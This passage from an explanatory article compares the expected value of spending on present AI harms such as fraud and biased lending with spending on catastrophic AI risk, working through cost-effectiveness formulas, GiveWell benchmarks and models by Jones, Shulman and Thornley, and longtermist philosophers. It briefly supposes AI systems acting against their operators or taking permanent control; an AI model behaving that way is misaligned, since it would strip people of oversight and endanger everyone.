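# Expected-value comparisons of work on present AI harms and work on catastrophic AI risk

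## The comparison and the arithmetic behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) already harms people. Software for hiring, lending and policing treats some groups worse than others, criminals use cloned voices and machine-written messages to steal money, and some workers lose their jobs or end up in worse ones. Many AI researchers also take seriously the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or that humans will permanently lose control over AI systems. Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk draw on the same limited money, staff and political attention, and people who fund, regulate or study AI disagree about which deserves more. One way to compare them is to estimate how much good an extra dollar or hour would do for each, allowing for the chance that it does none.

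Suppose a foundation has $1 million left to give this year. It could fund a small anti-fraud unit that traces and shuts down AI-assisted scams, or research on preventing loss of control, where advanced AI systems act against the people who run them and nobody can stop them. A regulator with one unassigned analyst faces the same choice about how to use that analyst's time. The anti-fraud unit will almost certainly help somebody, and next year the foundation can try to measure how much. The research probably won't affect whether humanity survives, and nobody will be able to check whether it did, but if it does, it will affect eight billion people.

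### Expected value and the next dollar

Expected value is a way to compare a near-certain benefit with an unlikely one. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, the same as saving 10 for certain.

Funders use this reasoning on ordinary problems. *Cost-Effectiveness*, a guide to how the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) compares grants, works through the example of a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. The scanner helps only if official bodies validate its accuracy, national regulators then use it, and those regulators get lead out of the paint on sale. The funder multiplied its best guesses for these steps and expected the project to cut the world's lead burden by 0.16%, or about 23,000 years of healthy life, for $350,000. That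 is roughly $15 per year of healthy life, even though the project could fail at any step.

The foundation also needs to know the marginal effect of its money, meaning what the next dollar does given what others already spend. GiveWell (2021), which researches charities and recommends those that save or improve the most lives per dollar, explains the difference between marginal and average cost with an invented example about malaria nets. The first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. Another $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average over the whole programme is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million should expect to pay $8,000. An anti-fraud unit's past record is likewise an average, and if the unit took the easiest cases first, that record probably overstates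 what it would achieve on the next case.

The value of an additional dollar changes as funding grows. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the minimum it requires of a grant from 8 times its benchmark (the good that cash does for people living in poverty) to 6 times, and it expects this to allow about $90 million in grants it might not otherwise have made. Some worthwhile opportunities below the old minimum now get money, so the next dollar does a little less good than before.

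### Scale, tractability, neglectedness

Nobody can observe the good done by the next dollar against extinction, so analysts break it into pieces that they can at least argue about. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, uses three. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were gone. Tractability, which the charity calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one extra dollar represents, so it is high when current spending is low. Written as fractions, they multiply into the wanted quantity:

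good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate terms cancel. For extinction the same product takes a compact form:

**lives saved per dollar = elasticity × p × N / S**

Here p is the probability that AI causes extinction within some period, and N is the number of people at risk, so p × N is the expected death toll. S is total spending on reducing the risk over that period. Elasticity, the tractability term, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

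Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the risk p is 1%, the elasticity is 0.01, the population N is 8 billion and spending S is $10 billion. Raising spending by 1%, or $100 million, lowers the risk by 0.01% of itself, from 1% to 0.9999%. Some researchers call this one-in-a-million drop a microdoom when the risk is existential catastrophe. Across 8 billion people, it saves 8,000 expected lives, and $100 million divided by 8,000 is **$12,500 per expected life**. At that rate, lowering the risk by one basis point (one hundredth of a percentage point, or 800,000 expected deaths) costs $10 billion.

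The foundation's $1 million would therefore save 80 lives in expectation, through a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of preventing extinction. Much of the later disagreement is about whether anyone should accept an expected value that rests on so small a probability.

The formula already accounts for diminishing returns, since S is in the denominator. If the elasticity stays at 0.01 while spending doubles to $20 billion, the second $10 billion reduces the risk by only about 0.7 of a basis point, at an average of about $18,000 per life saved. The last of those dollars save lives at about $25,000 each. 80,000 Hours thinks returns across whole problem areas are usually roughly logarithmic like this, with each doubling of resources solving a similar share of the problem.

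Mistakes are easy to make here, and they multiply. Lizka Vaintrob's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a set of notes on back-of-the-envelope estimates of importance, tractability and neglectedness, warns in particular against using a broad version of the problem to measure scale and a narrow one to measure spending. Someone who counts the whole extinction risk in p, but only charitable grants in S, leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies and overestimates the value of the next dollar. Time periods can also be mismatched. If the toy case covers ten years and somebody enters one year's spending of $1 billion, the estimated cost drops to $1,250 per life, a tenfold improvement that comes entirely from entering the wrong figure.

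Vaintrob also thinks the method works best on narrow, similar problems, such as malaria and diabetes, and deserves less trust as the problems get broader, more speculative or less alike. Fraud and extinction are very different problems. She suggests estimating a particular project's effect directly and checking whether the result agrees with the method's. She also warns that the available work may affect only part of a problem. In her view, even unlimited spending on technical alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend) would not reduce the danger from rogue AI to nearly zero, so an elasticity taken from "problems in general" could be far too optimistic.

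Critics also question neglectedness as a guide to impact. A cause can be short of money because other funders overlooked it, or because they looked and found little worth doing. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that the more other funders share one's values, the less one can infer from low spending about the value of the next dollar, and that in the extreme case one can infer nothing. 80,000 Hours accepts a version of this argument, saying that neglect is a good sign only where others neglect the problem for bad reasons. In the formula, a small S is sometimes evidence of a small elasticity, so an analyst who treats the two as independent can overestimate the value of additional funding.

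### The break-even probability

Whether $12,500 per life is cheap depends on what else the money could do. The usual comparison is with GiveWell's estimates for its top charities. Averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024, the estimated cost of saving a life is $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives that get infants vaccinated and $5,500 for malaria nets. On these figures, the toy catastrophe project costs two to four times as much per life saved as malaria work.

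Rearranging the formula turns this into a question about p. Call the cost of saving one life, or doing an equal amount of good, through the rival project c. The two projects do equal good per dollar when

**p\* = S / (elasticity × N × c)**

If the chance of extinction is above p\*, a dollar spent against catastrophe does more than a dollar spent on the rival, and below p\* it does less. With the toy inputs and a c of $4,500, p\* is about 2.8%. It is just as sensitive to the other inputs as to c. Raising the elasticity from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers p\* to 0.28%, and reducing it to 0.001 raises p\* to 28%. So two people who agree on the chance of extinction can still disagree about which dollar does more, because one of them thinks money is ten times as effective at reducing that chance. Break-even values from real inputs come later, after the evidence on each input.

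GiveWell's cost-effectiveness figures are firmer than any on the catastrophe side, but GiveWell still calls them "extremely rough" and asks readers not to take them literally. In trials, for example, vitamin A cut child deaths by 19% on average, while GiveWell now estimates a reduction of between 1% and 11% in the places where it models the programme. The published costs are also averages of past grants. GiveWell expects its grants to become less cost-effective over time, particularly if its funding grows fast, so saving another life probably costs more than $4,500, and a higher c lowers p\*.

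### Putting fraud, illness and death in one unit

An anti-fraud unit mostly saves money rather than lives, so estimating its c requires deciding how much money is worth as much as a life. There is more than one respectable way to decide that.

Health economists measure lost health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness, so the number of DALYs in a death depends on the person's age. 80,000 Hours equates 100 healthy years with two lives in one place in its scoring tables and three in another, so a life equals between 33 and 50 healthy years. Malaria mostly kills children under five, while extinction would kill people of every age, who on average have fewer years left. Counting healthy years instead of deaths therefore shifts the result a little toward malaria nets.

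Coefficient Giving then converts health into money. Its unit is the benefit of giving one dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. It uses a logarithmic model, in which a 1% raise is worth the same to everybody, so a dollar given to somebody who earns $500 a year counts as 100 units. The funder values a healthy year at 100,000 units, which it picked from the middle of a wide range. Most studies find that people would give up between six months' and ten years' income for one more healthy year, or $25,000 to $500,000 for somebody earning $50,000. According to an earlier account by Open Philanthropy, the funder previously valued a healthy year at $50,000, so anyone comparing old and new estimates has to check which conversion they use.

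Government practice gives some support to the current figure. GiveWell notes that the values governments place on preventing deaths often imply that a healthy year is worth two to three times as much as a year of doubled income. In Coefficient Giving's model, a year of doubled income is worth about 34,700 units, so the current figure for a healthy year gives a ratio of 2.9.

Coefficient Giving lowered its minimum standard for grants in July from 2,000 units of benefit per dollar to 1,000, or one healthy year for every $100 (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). At 33 to 50 healthy years per life, that is $3,300 to $5,000 per life, close to GiveWell's range.

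This conversion shows how much the anti-fraud unit must spend to do as much good as saving one life. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each dollar it spends prevents $10 in losses to people who earn $50,000. If saving a life adds 50 healthy years, it is worth 5 million units of value, and the anti-fraud unit must spend $500,000 to match it. If the victims earn $25,000, each dollar saved counts double and the cost falls to $250,000.

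How steeply the weight should rise as income falls is disputed. The general rule multiplies each dollar by (reference income ÷ recipient's income) raised to some power, and the logarithmic model sets that power at 1. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the British government's manual for appraising policy, also assumes 1, though it lists studies that arrive at 1.3 and 1.5. At 1.5, a dollar for a fraud victim on $25,000 counts 2.8 times instead of twice, while a dollar for somebody on $500 counts 1,000 times instead of 100. The choice of power therefore matters much more when extinction is compared with cash for the very poor than when it is compared with fraud in rich countries. In November 2023 the White House budget office issued guidance that included income weights, but it rescinded the guidance in February 2025. *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity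 in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) discusses the reversal.

Regulators more often start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount a government will pay to prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to escape a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death among them. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that figure, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Many analysts still use a round $10 million, and the economist Charles Jones also uses the VSL in a fuller model of AI spending.

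The three rivals give very different answers in the toy case:

| Rival use of the dollar | Cost per life-equivalent (c) | Break-even extinction probability (p\*) |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell-style health programme | $4,500 | 2.8% |
| Invented anti-fraud unit, $10 saved per $1 | $500,000 | 0.025% |
| US safety rule that only just justifies its cost | $14.2 million | 0.0009% |

Changing the alternative that the project is compared with changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000, more than most disputes about p could. A project that is a poor buy for a donor who could fund malaria nets may be an excellent buy for a transport ministry. But the ministry would want N to count only its own citizens, since it answers to them. If N is 340 million Americans instead of 8 billion people, the toy project costs about $294,000 per American life. Its benefit-cost ratio, the dollars of benefit for each dollar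 spent, is then about 48, so the project still easily passes a benefit-cost test.

Replacing Coefficient Giving's value of a life with the VSL also makes the anti-fraud unit look worse, raising its c from $500,000 to $1.42 million. A higher dollar value per life means the unit has to save more money from fraud to match saving one life.

Some regulators decline to make the conversion. GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of rules on fine particles and ozone, saying the estimates were too uncertain. In the same rule, the agency still put a dollar figure on the costs to industry. The legal scholar Richard Revesz objected that benefits without a figure are easier to ignore. Biased decisions raise the same problem. An analyst can count a wrongly refused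 loan as lost income, but the total leaves out the unfairness of the refusal unless someone assigns it a value.

### The price of a staff hour

For the regulator with a spare analyst, the simplest method is to convert hours into dollars and use the same formula. 80,000 Hours, in its table for scoring neglectedness, treats ten full-time staff as equivalent to $1 million a year, or about $55 an hour if each works 1,800 hours. The figure is much higher when it includes management, fundraising and all other operating costs. GiveWell spent $23 million on its operations in 2025, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*, and its *Our Top Charities* mentions more than 70,000 hours of research a year, which works out to roughly $330 per research hour. The foundation's $1 million buys about 18,000 hours at the lower rate and 3,000 at the higher one.

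These prices matter when an organisation is choosing between hiring and making grants. They matter much less to the regulator, who pays the analyst the same salary either way and so only has to compare how much an hour of this person's work achieves on each side. Skill can easily be the largest factor in that comparison. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer, so an analyst who has spent ten years on payment fraud may do more good by staying there, even if the average hour of work on catastrophic risk does more good than the average hour on fraud.

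### The missing side of the comparison

Most published estimates compare work on catastrophic AI risk with malaria nets, not with work on AI's present harms. In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities modelled twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk. It compared them with bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, campaigns for cage-free hens, and two projects to improve how farmed shrimp live or are slaughtered. Other estimates use pandemics or nuclear war as the comparison, and very few use biased algorithms, fraud or lost jobs.

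Comparing a project with malaria nets makes sense for a donor who can give anywhere, because that donor should use the best alternative available as the benchmark, and nets have good trials behind them. But a consumer-protection agency or a foundation whose charter limits it to AI cannot buy nets. For them, c is the cost of a life-equivalent through work on fraud, bias or employment, and no organisation publishes a maintained figure for that as GiveWell does for malaria. An estimate has to start from separate evidence on how large each harm is, how much of it a given programme prevents, what the programme costs and how much the victims of the harm earn.

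## The case for catastrophe first, counting only people now alive

Several economists and philosophers claim that a rich country applying its ordinary cost-benefit rules to AI would spend far more on preventing catastrophe than it does now, even if it gave no weight to anyone not yet born. In the simplest version of the argument, a 1% chance that AI kills everyone is a 1% chance of death for each person now alive. At $10 million per statistical life, removing that risk is worth $100,000 per American, more than the country produces per person in a year.

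The method is older than the worry about AI. In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007) discusses all four risks in a long review, *The Big One*. Walsh (2017), in *The Right Price for Defending Against Existential Risk of Asteroids*, gives the calculation for asteroids. At $2 million a life, a strike that kills 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion. If the yearly chance of such a strike is 1 in 250,000, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, compared with about $50 million of spending on defence. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, mostly counted future lives, but also calculated that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation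 left. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes this result.

### Jones's model

The fullest application to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts from Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so Jones suggests that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He uses Covid to show that people will give up a lot to avoid a small chance of death, without claiming that 4% was the right amount.

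The comparison is imperfect, partly because of who benefits. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home mainly lowered their own risk, and that a government that buys vaccines can give them to its own citizens first. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, including people in countries that pay nothing.

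Jones then builds a model with one representative person, who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. Consumption is enjoyable now. Spending on risk reduction raises the chance of being alive later to enjoy everything else. The person should keep moving money into risk reduction until the last dollar costs as much enjoyment today as it adds in expected future life. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing risk, this happens when

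**s ÷ (1 − s) = elasticity × extinction risk × value of life**

Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He first tries values he considers low for the other two terms, an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

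The full model depends on how the elasticity changes as spending grows, so he assumes a curve. With no spending, the one-time risk of extinction is 1%, and it arrives after ten years. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price. Spending one year's GDP would halve the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would halve the removable part again. At these baseline values, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

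Halving either the initial risk to 0.5% or the value of a life to $5 million reduces the recommended share to 8.3%. Of the changes Jones makes one at a time, assuming that only a fifth of the risk is removable lowers the share most, but only to 5.9%.

Jones doesn't know the true inputs, so he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The risk ranged evenly from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

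That 8.1% is the average of the best budgets for many situations, some where spending works well and some where it does almost nothing. A government has to choose one budget without knowing which situation it is in, and the best choice may differ from that average.

### When the model says to spend nothing

The zeros come from cases where even the first dollar does too little. Under Jones's curve, spending is worthwhile only if

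effectiveness × removable share × risk × value of life > 1

Effectiveness describes how quickly spending uses up the removable risk over the ten years. Jones approximates it as 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the removable share is 0.5. The value of life falls from 180 to about 120 years of consumption, because a 40-year-old will have fewer years left when the risk arrives and Jones discounts the future slightly. The left side is then 5 × 0.5 × 120 = 300 times the risk, so spending nothing is best when the risk is below 1/300, or about **0.33%**. Without the approximation, effectiveness is −10 × ln(0.5) = 6.93, and the threshold falls to about **0.24%**.

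Under this model, anyone who puts the chance of extinction over the decade at 0.1% should therefore spend nothing, even if they value each life at $10 million. Some forecasters give estimates that low.

The true threshold is probably a good deal higher, because the model's results are inconsistent with its inputs. If spending a year's GDP lowers the risk of dying from 1% to 0.75%, each American pays about $85,000 for that cut. At the $10 million the government would pay to save a life, the cut is worth only $25,000. Jones also calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

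The cause appears to be a mismatch of time units. Jones measures the value of life in single years of consumption, but people make the sacrifice in each of ten years, and the model counts it only once. Counting all ten years raises the threshold tenfold, to about 2.4%, or 3.3% by the approximation. The best amount to spend is then zero at the baseline risk of 1% and, by a rough recalculation, in most of the simulations too. Jones presented the original results again in slides in August 2025, and still concludes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

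The general claim can still hold after this correction, because the correction's effect depends mainly on Jones's curve. A year of US GDP is about $31 trillion, and nobody has evidence about what spending on that scale would do. On his curve, the first billion dollars are barely more effective per dollar than the first trillion. If the best opportunities come early, as they usually do on a neglected problem, the first billion should achieve much more per dollar.

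His simpler formula allows for that. With an elasticity fixed at 0.01, a 1% risk and a life valued at $10 million, the right amount to spend is 0.01 × 0.01 × $10 million, or $1,000 per American over the decade. That is about $34 billion a year for the whole country, or 0.1% of GDP.

This is much less than Jones recommends. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he put the minimum at 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". A budget of $34 billion would still fit that quotation, since Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, whose own argument comes below, put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year when they wrote. The case for a very large increase therefore depends on whether the elasticity is anywhere near 0.01, a value Jones offers as plausible but has not measured.

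### If safety work slows AI down

Jones treats risk reduction as something people can buy without changing how AI develops. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated so easily, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI's development. What the money would buy is also less clear than it was with Covid.

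This matters more when only living people count, because all of them will eventually die anyway. In earlier work that his slides summarise, Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for AI that raises growth to 10% a year. He concluded that fairly cautious people should accept 2% or less. But if AI also cured diseases and halved death rates, even they should accept about 25%, since it makes little difference to them whether they die of cancer or of AI. A safety measure that delayed such cures by ten years would lead to the deaths of many people now alive. The case based on living people therefore supports safety research more clearly than it supports a long pause.

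Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study the same trade-off and reach even larger numbers. Their planner acts for humanity and chooses whether to develop AI that would take over the economy and raise growth to 30% a year. At a level of caution they consider realistic and a 3% discount rate, the planner should accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If nobody can stop the technology, the planner should give up at least 10% of consumption every year forever to remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction fifty years later.

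The 10% is the price of removing the risk completely, and Growiec and Prettner don't estimate whether any amount of money could do that. Their planner also adds up welfare indefinitely, so people not yet born count to some extent. The tolerable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the same growth and discount rates, the tolerable risk is 45% when their measure of risk aversion is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5, and about 0.001% when it is 2.

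### A package of measures with a price

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley price a list of measures the US government could take over ten years, rather than asking how much of GDP a perfectly rational society would give up. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a lower threshold than extinction, and they include nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

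| Measure | Assumed cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, extended to a decade | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors rivers and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
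| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, and Shulman and Thornley use $400 billion to be safe. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics, and the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 5%. Spread evenly over the century, those figures imply a risk of about 1.85% per decade, and a chance of about 1% that an American alive today dies in such a catastrophe within ten years.

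They then assume the whole package lowers the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make this plausible, they ask the reader to picture a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This claim is a judgment, and they acknowledge that defending it fully would take more space than they have.

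A catastrophe that kills five billion out of nine billion people would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9, so cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, and they discount at 7% a year, the highest rate that federal guidance then required. The discounted benefit is $646 billion, including about $517 billion for Americans who are already alive, and both figures exceed the cost.

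These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is a better estimate, which raises the benefit-cost ratio from 1.6 to more than 5. If we also use the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is more than 20.

This argument is stronger than Jones's because it is based on specific measures and counts only American lives. But it supports AI spending less than it seems to, because the package could pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and the pandemic measures could probably justify their cost on their own. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the yearly chance of another pandemic like Covid by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year to the United States, more than those measures cost.

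Their figures do show what the AI part would have to achieve on its own. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, spending $10 billion on AI risk pays off when it lowers the ten-year risk by about 0.0015 points, or 15 in a million. Ord's 10% per century implies roughly 1% per decade, so the money would need to remove about one part in 700 of the risk, which seems modest. But if someone puts the ten-year risk at 0.01%, the same $10 billion would have to remove 15% of it, and few people would be confident of that.

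### The cost of a year of life

Both of these arguments value American lives at American prices. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, counts everyone alive and puts no price on their lives. Lewis asks how much of the case for preventing extinction remains on a "person-affecting" view, which holds that an outcome is good or bad only because of what it does to particular people, so that creating additional happy people has little or no value.

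Lewis took the average person to have 32.5 years left, based on an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. With 7.6 billion people alive, extinction would therefore mean the loss of 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction from all causes over the century, spread evenly, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and removes 1% of the risk. These central values give about $4,000 per year of life saved. When he allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, he got a range of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

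He concluded that preventing extinction is good value for money on this view, but probably not the best value. It compares well with the extra health care that rich countries pay for, but badly with the best global health programmes.

A commenter on Lewis's post, more worried about AI than Lewis, supposed that the chance of extinction within fifty years is 10% and that a one-off $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. On those assumptions, the cost is $125 per life, or about $4 per year of life, far cheaper than malaria nets. Both count only people now alive, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, entirely because they make different assumptions about the risk and how much money can reduce it.

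The argument also depends on timing. If only people alive today count, preventing extinction in 2090 does very little good, since most of them will have died by then. The argument is strongest for someone who expects the danger within the next decade or two. Many people who worry about AI do expect that, but Lewis's calculation spreads the risk evenly over time.

### Whose yardstick

The weakest point in the case is its choice of comparison. In Jones's model, people can use their money only to reduce the risk or to consume. If spending on risk reduction comes out ahead in the model, it is better than somewhat more of everything Americans ordinarily buy. It could still be worse than spending on malaria nets or an anti-fraud unit.

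At $10 million per life, a project could cost 2,000 times as much per life saved as GiveWell's top charities and still pass Jones's test. The table below converts the estimates to one unit. The rows for Shulman and Thornley's package include deaths in every country, use Lewis's 32.5 years per person, and apply no discounting.

| Use of the money | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's minimum standard for grants | $100 |
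| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.5-point cut | about $500 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, 0.1-point cut | about $2,500 |
| Lewis's project | $9,200 |
| Invented anti-fraud unit, $10 saved per $1 | $10,000 |
| Most that a $10 million value of life would justify, with 40 years left | $250,000 |

Under all three catastrophe estimates, a donor who can give anywhere should prefer malaria work. A donor choosing between catastrophe work and the anti-fraud unit should prefer Shulman and Thornley's package to the unit, but would find Lewis's project about equal to it. The package is mostly biodefence and the anti-fraud unit is imaginary, so we can't draw conclusions about AI from either result. But they show that when only people now alive are counted, catastrophe work can rank above work on a present harm and still rank below global health work.

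Defenders can reply that a government spends its citizens' money, so it should use the value those citizens put on their own safety. Shulman and Thornley add that cost-benefit analysis is already the American government's standard method. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave those analyses too little weight. The Supreme Court indicated in 2015 that agencies may not impose costs that significantly exceed the benefits. An official who values a life far less in AI policy than in car safety needs a reason for the difference.

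That is a good reply to somebody who thinks the government should spend nothing on catastrophe because malaria nets are cheaper, since the same person would have to object to most American road-safety rules. It is less useful for setting budgets. The legal requirements apply to regulations, but Congress can fund or refuse to fund research without any such test, and it also pays for foreign aid, which can save lives for less money.

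It is also unclear that citizens want to pay this much to prevent extinction. Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly against the risk from AI, but compares Jones's value of life with the value implied by US spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier roughly estimates that about $3 billion halved the chance of an asteroid devastating the country, which implies a value of around $750,000 per American life. That is a tenth of the figure Jones uses for lives ten years from now. Spending was this low even though 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority.

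Perhaps the public doesn't regard extinction as the sum of everybody's individual deaths, or people find tiny probabilities hard to judge. If each life is valued at $750,000, Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of the benefit falls from $646 billion to about $69 billion, well below the cost, and their most favourable ratio of benefit to cost falls from about 20 down to 1.3.

Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, defended cost-benefit analysis of extinction in a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). Leigh granted that nobody can specify the probabilities as an insurer would, but argued that without the method governments would lack a disciplined way to judge the size of the loss. His argument is a reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't establish which projects a government should fund first once it has done so.

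When money is short, a government that applies its own cost-benefit test should start with the projects that have the highest benefit-cost ratios. The hypothetical anti-fraud unit has a ratio of 10. Shulman and Thornley's package ranks below it at their cautious ratio of 1.6 but above it at their preferred ratio of more than 20. Both projects pass the test, so a government with enough money should fund both. If it can afford only one, the choice depends on how much the package reduces the risk, how far to discount the future and what value to place on a life.

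## The case for catastrophe first, counting future generations

The calculations so far count only people now alive, except for a variant in which Jones adds one future generation. Philosophers who put catastrophe first usually count everyone who could ever live. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild and their descendants might flourish for billions of years.

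In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue that the expected number of future people is enormous, even on conservative estimates, and that what happens to them matters as much as what happens to us. They conclude that in many situations the effect on the long-run future is the most important feature of our actions, a view they call strong longtermism. When applied to extinction, the argument also needs the premise that more happy lives make a better world, which the person-affecting view rejects.

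### Multiplying by everyone who might live

In 2013, Nick Bostrom published a well-known version of this argument, which the philosopher David Thorstad examines in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Bostrom cautiously assumes that one billion people will live on Earth at any time for another billion years, which amounts to 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. On that assumption, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Existential risk here includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

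Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), adds that the danger is unusually high now. He puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He thinks humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, and that humanity could have a very long future if it survives until its wisdom catches up.

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill apply the multiplication to AI. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century, and they estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. At those minimums, $1 billion lowers the risk by 10 in a million, the same as the invented project that saved a life for $12,500 when only people now alive were counted.

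Their most cautious estimate of the future has 10 billion people per century living on Earth for a million years, or 100 trillion (10¹⁴) future lives. It assigns zero probability to space settlement and conscious digital minds. On this estimate, the $1 billion saves a billion lives in expectation, at $1 each. That is 100 lives per $100, compared with 0.025 lives if the $100 buys bed nets.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10²⁴ future lives, which would make $100 spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk as valuable as saving a trillion lives. They think even this estimate is low. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way would add at least 10³² expected lives, so most of the total comes from the largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously. The case therefore depends on very small probabilities of very large populations, which is why they also report the cautious figure.

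A larger N lowers the break-even extinction probability. For the first toy project, compared with an alternative that saves a life for $4,500, it falls from 2.8% when N is 8 billion to about 2 in a million when N is 100 trillion.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that an action's effects can fade with time, and that this makes the near future more important in some decisions. They think extinction is an exception because it is irreversible and humanity could last a very long time if it survives. They make a similar argument about an AI system, or a dictator using one, taking permanent control. Such a world could still contain a huge number of beings, so this argument depends more on how well future lives go and less on the value of adding people.

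All these figures are for the next dollar at low levels of spending. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure strong longtermism would hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, likewise describes a gap between the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish and more expansive versions.

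### Ord's simple model

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, expected-value reasoning and the claim that additional lives are good. He objects that Bostrom and others treat the size of the future as fixed. If extinction risk is high and stays high, humanity probably won't last long, so there is much less future to save.

He develops the point in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that Ord devised. Every century of human life has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of getting through the first century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of every century that humanity might complete gives

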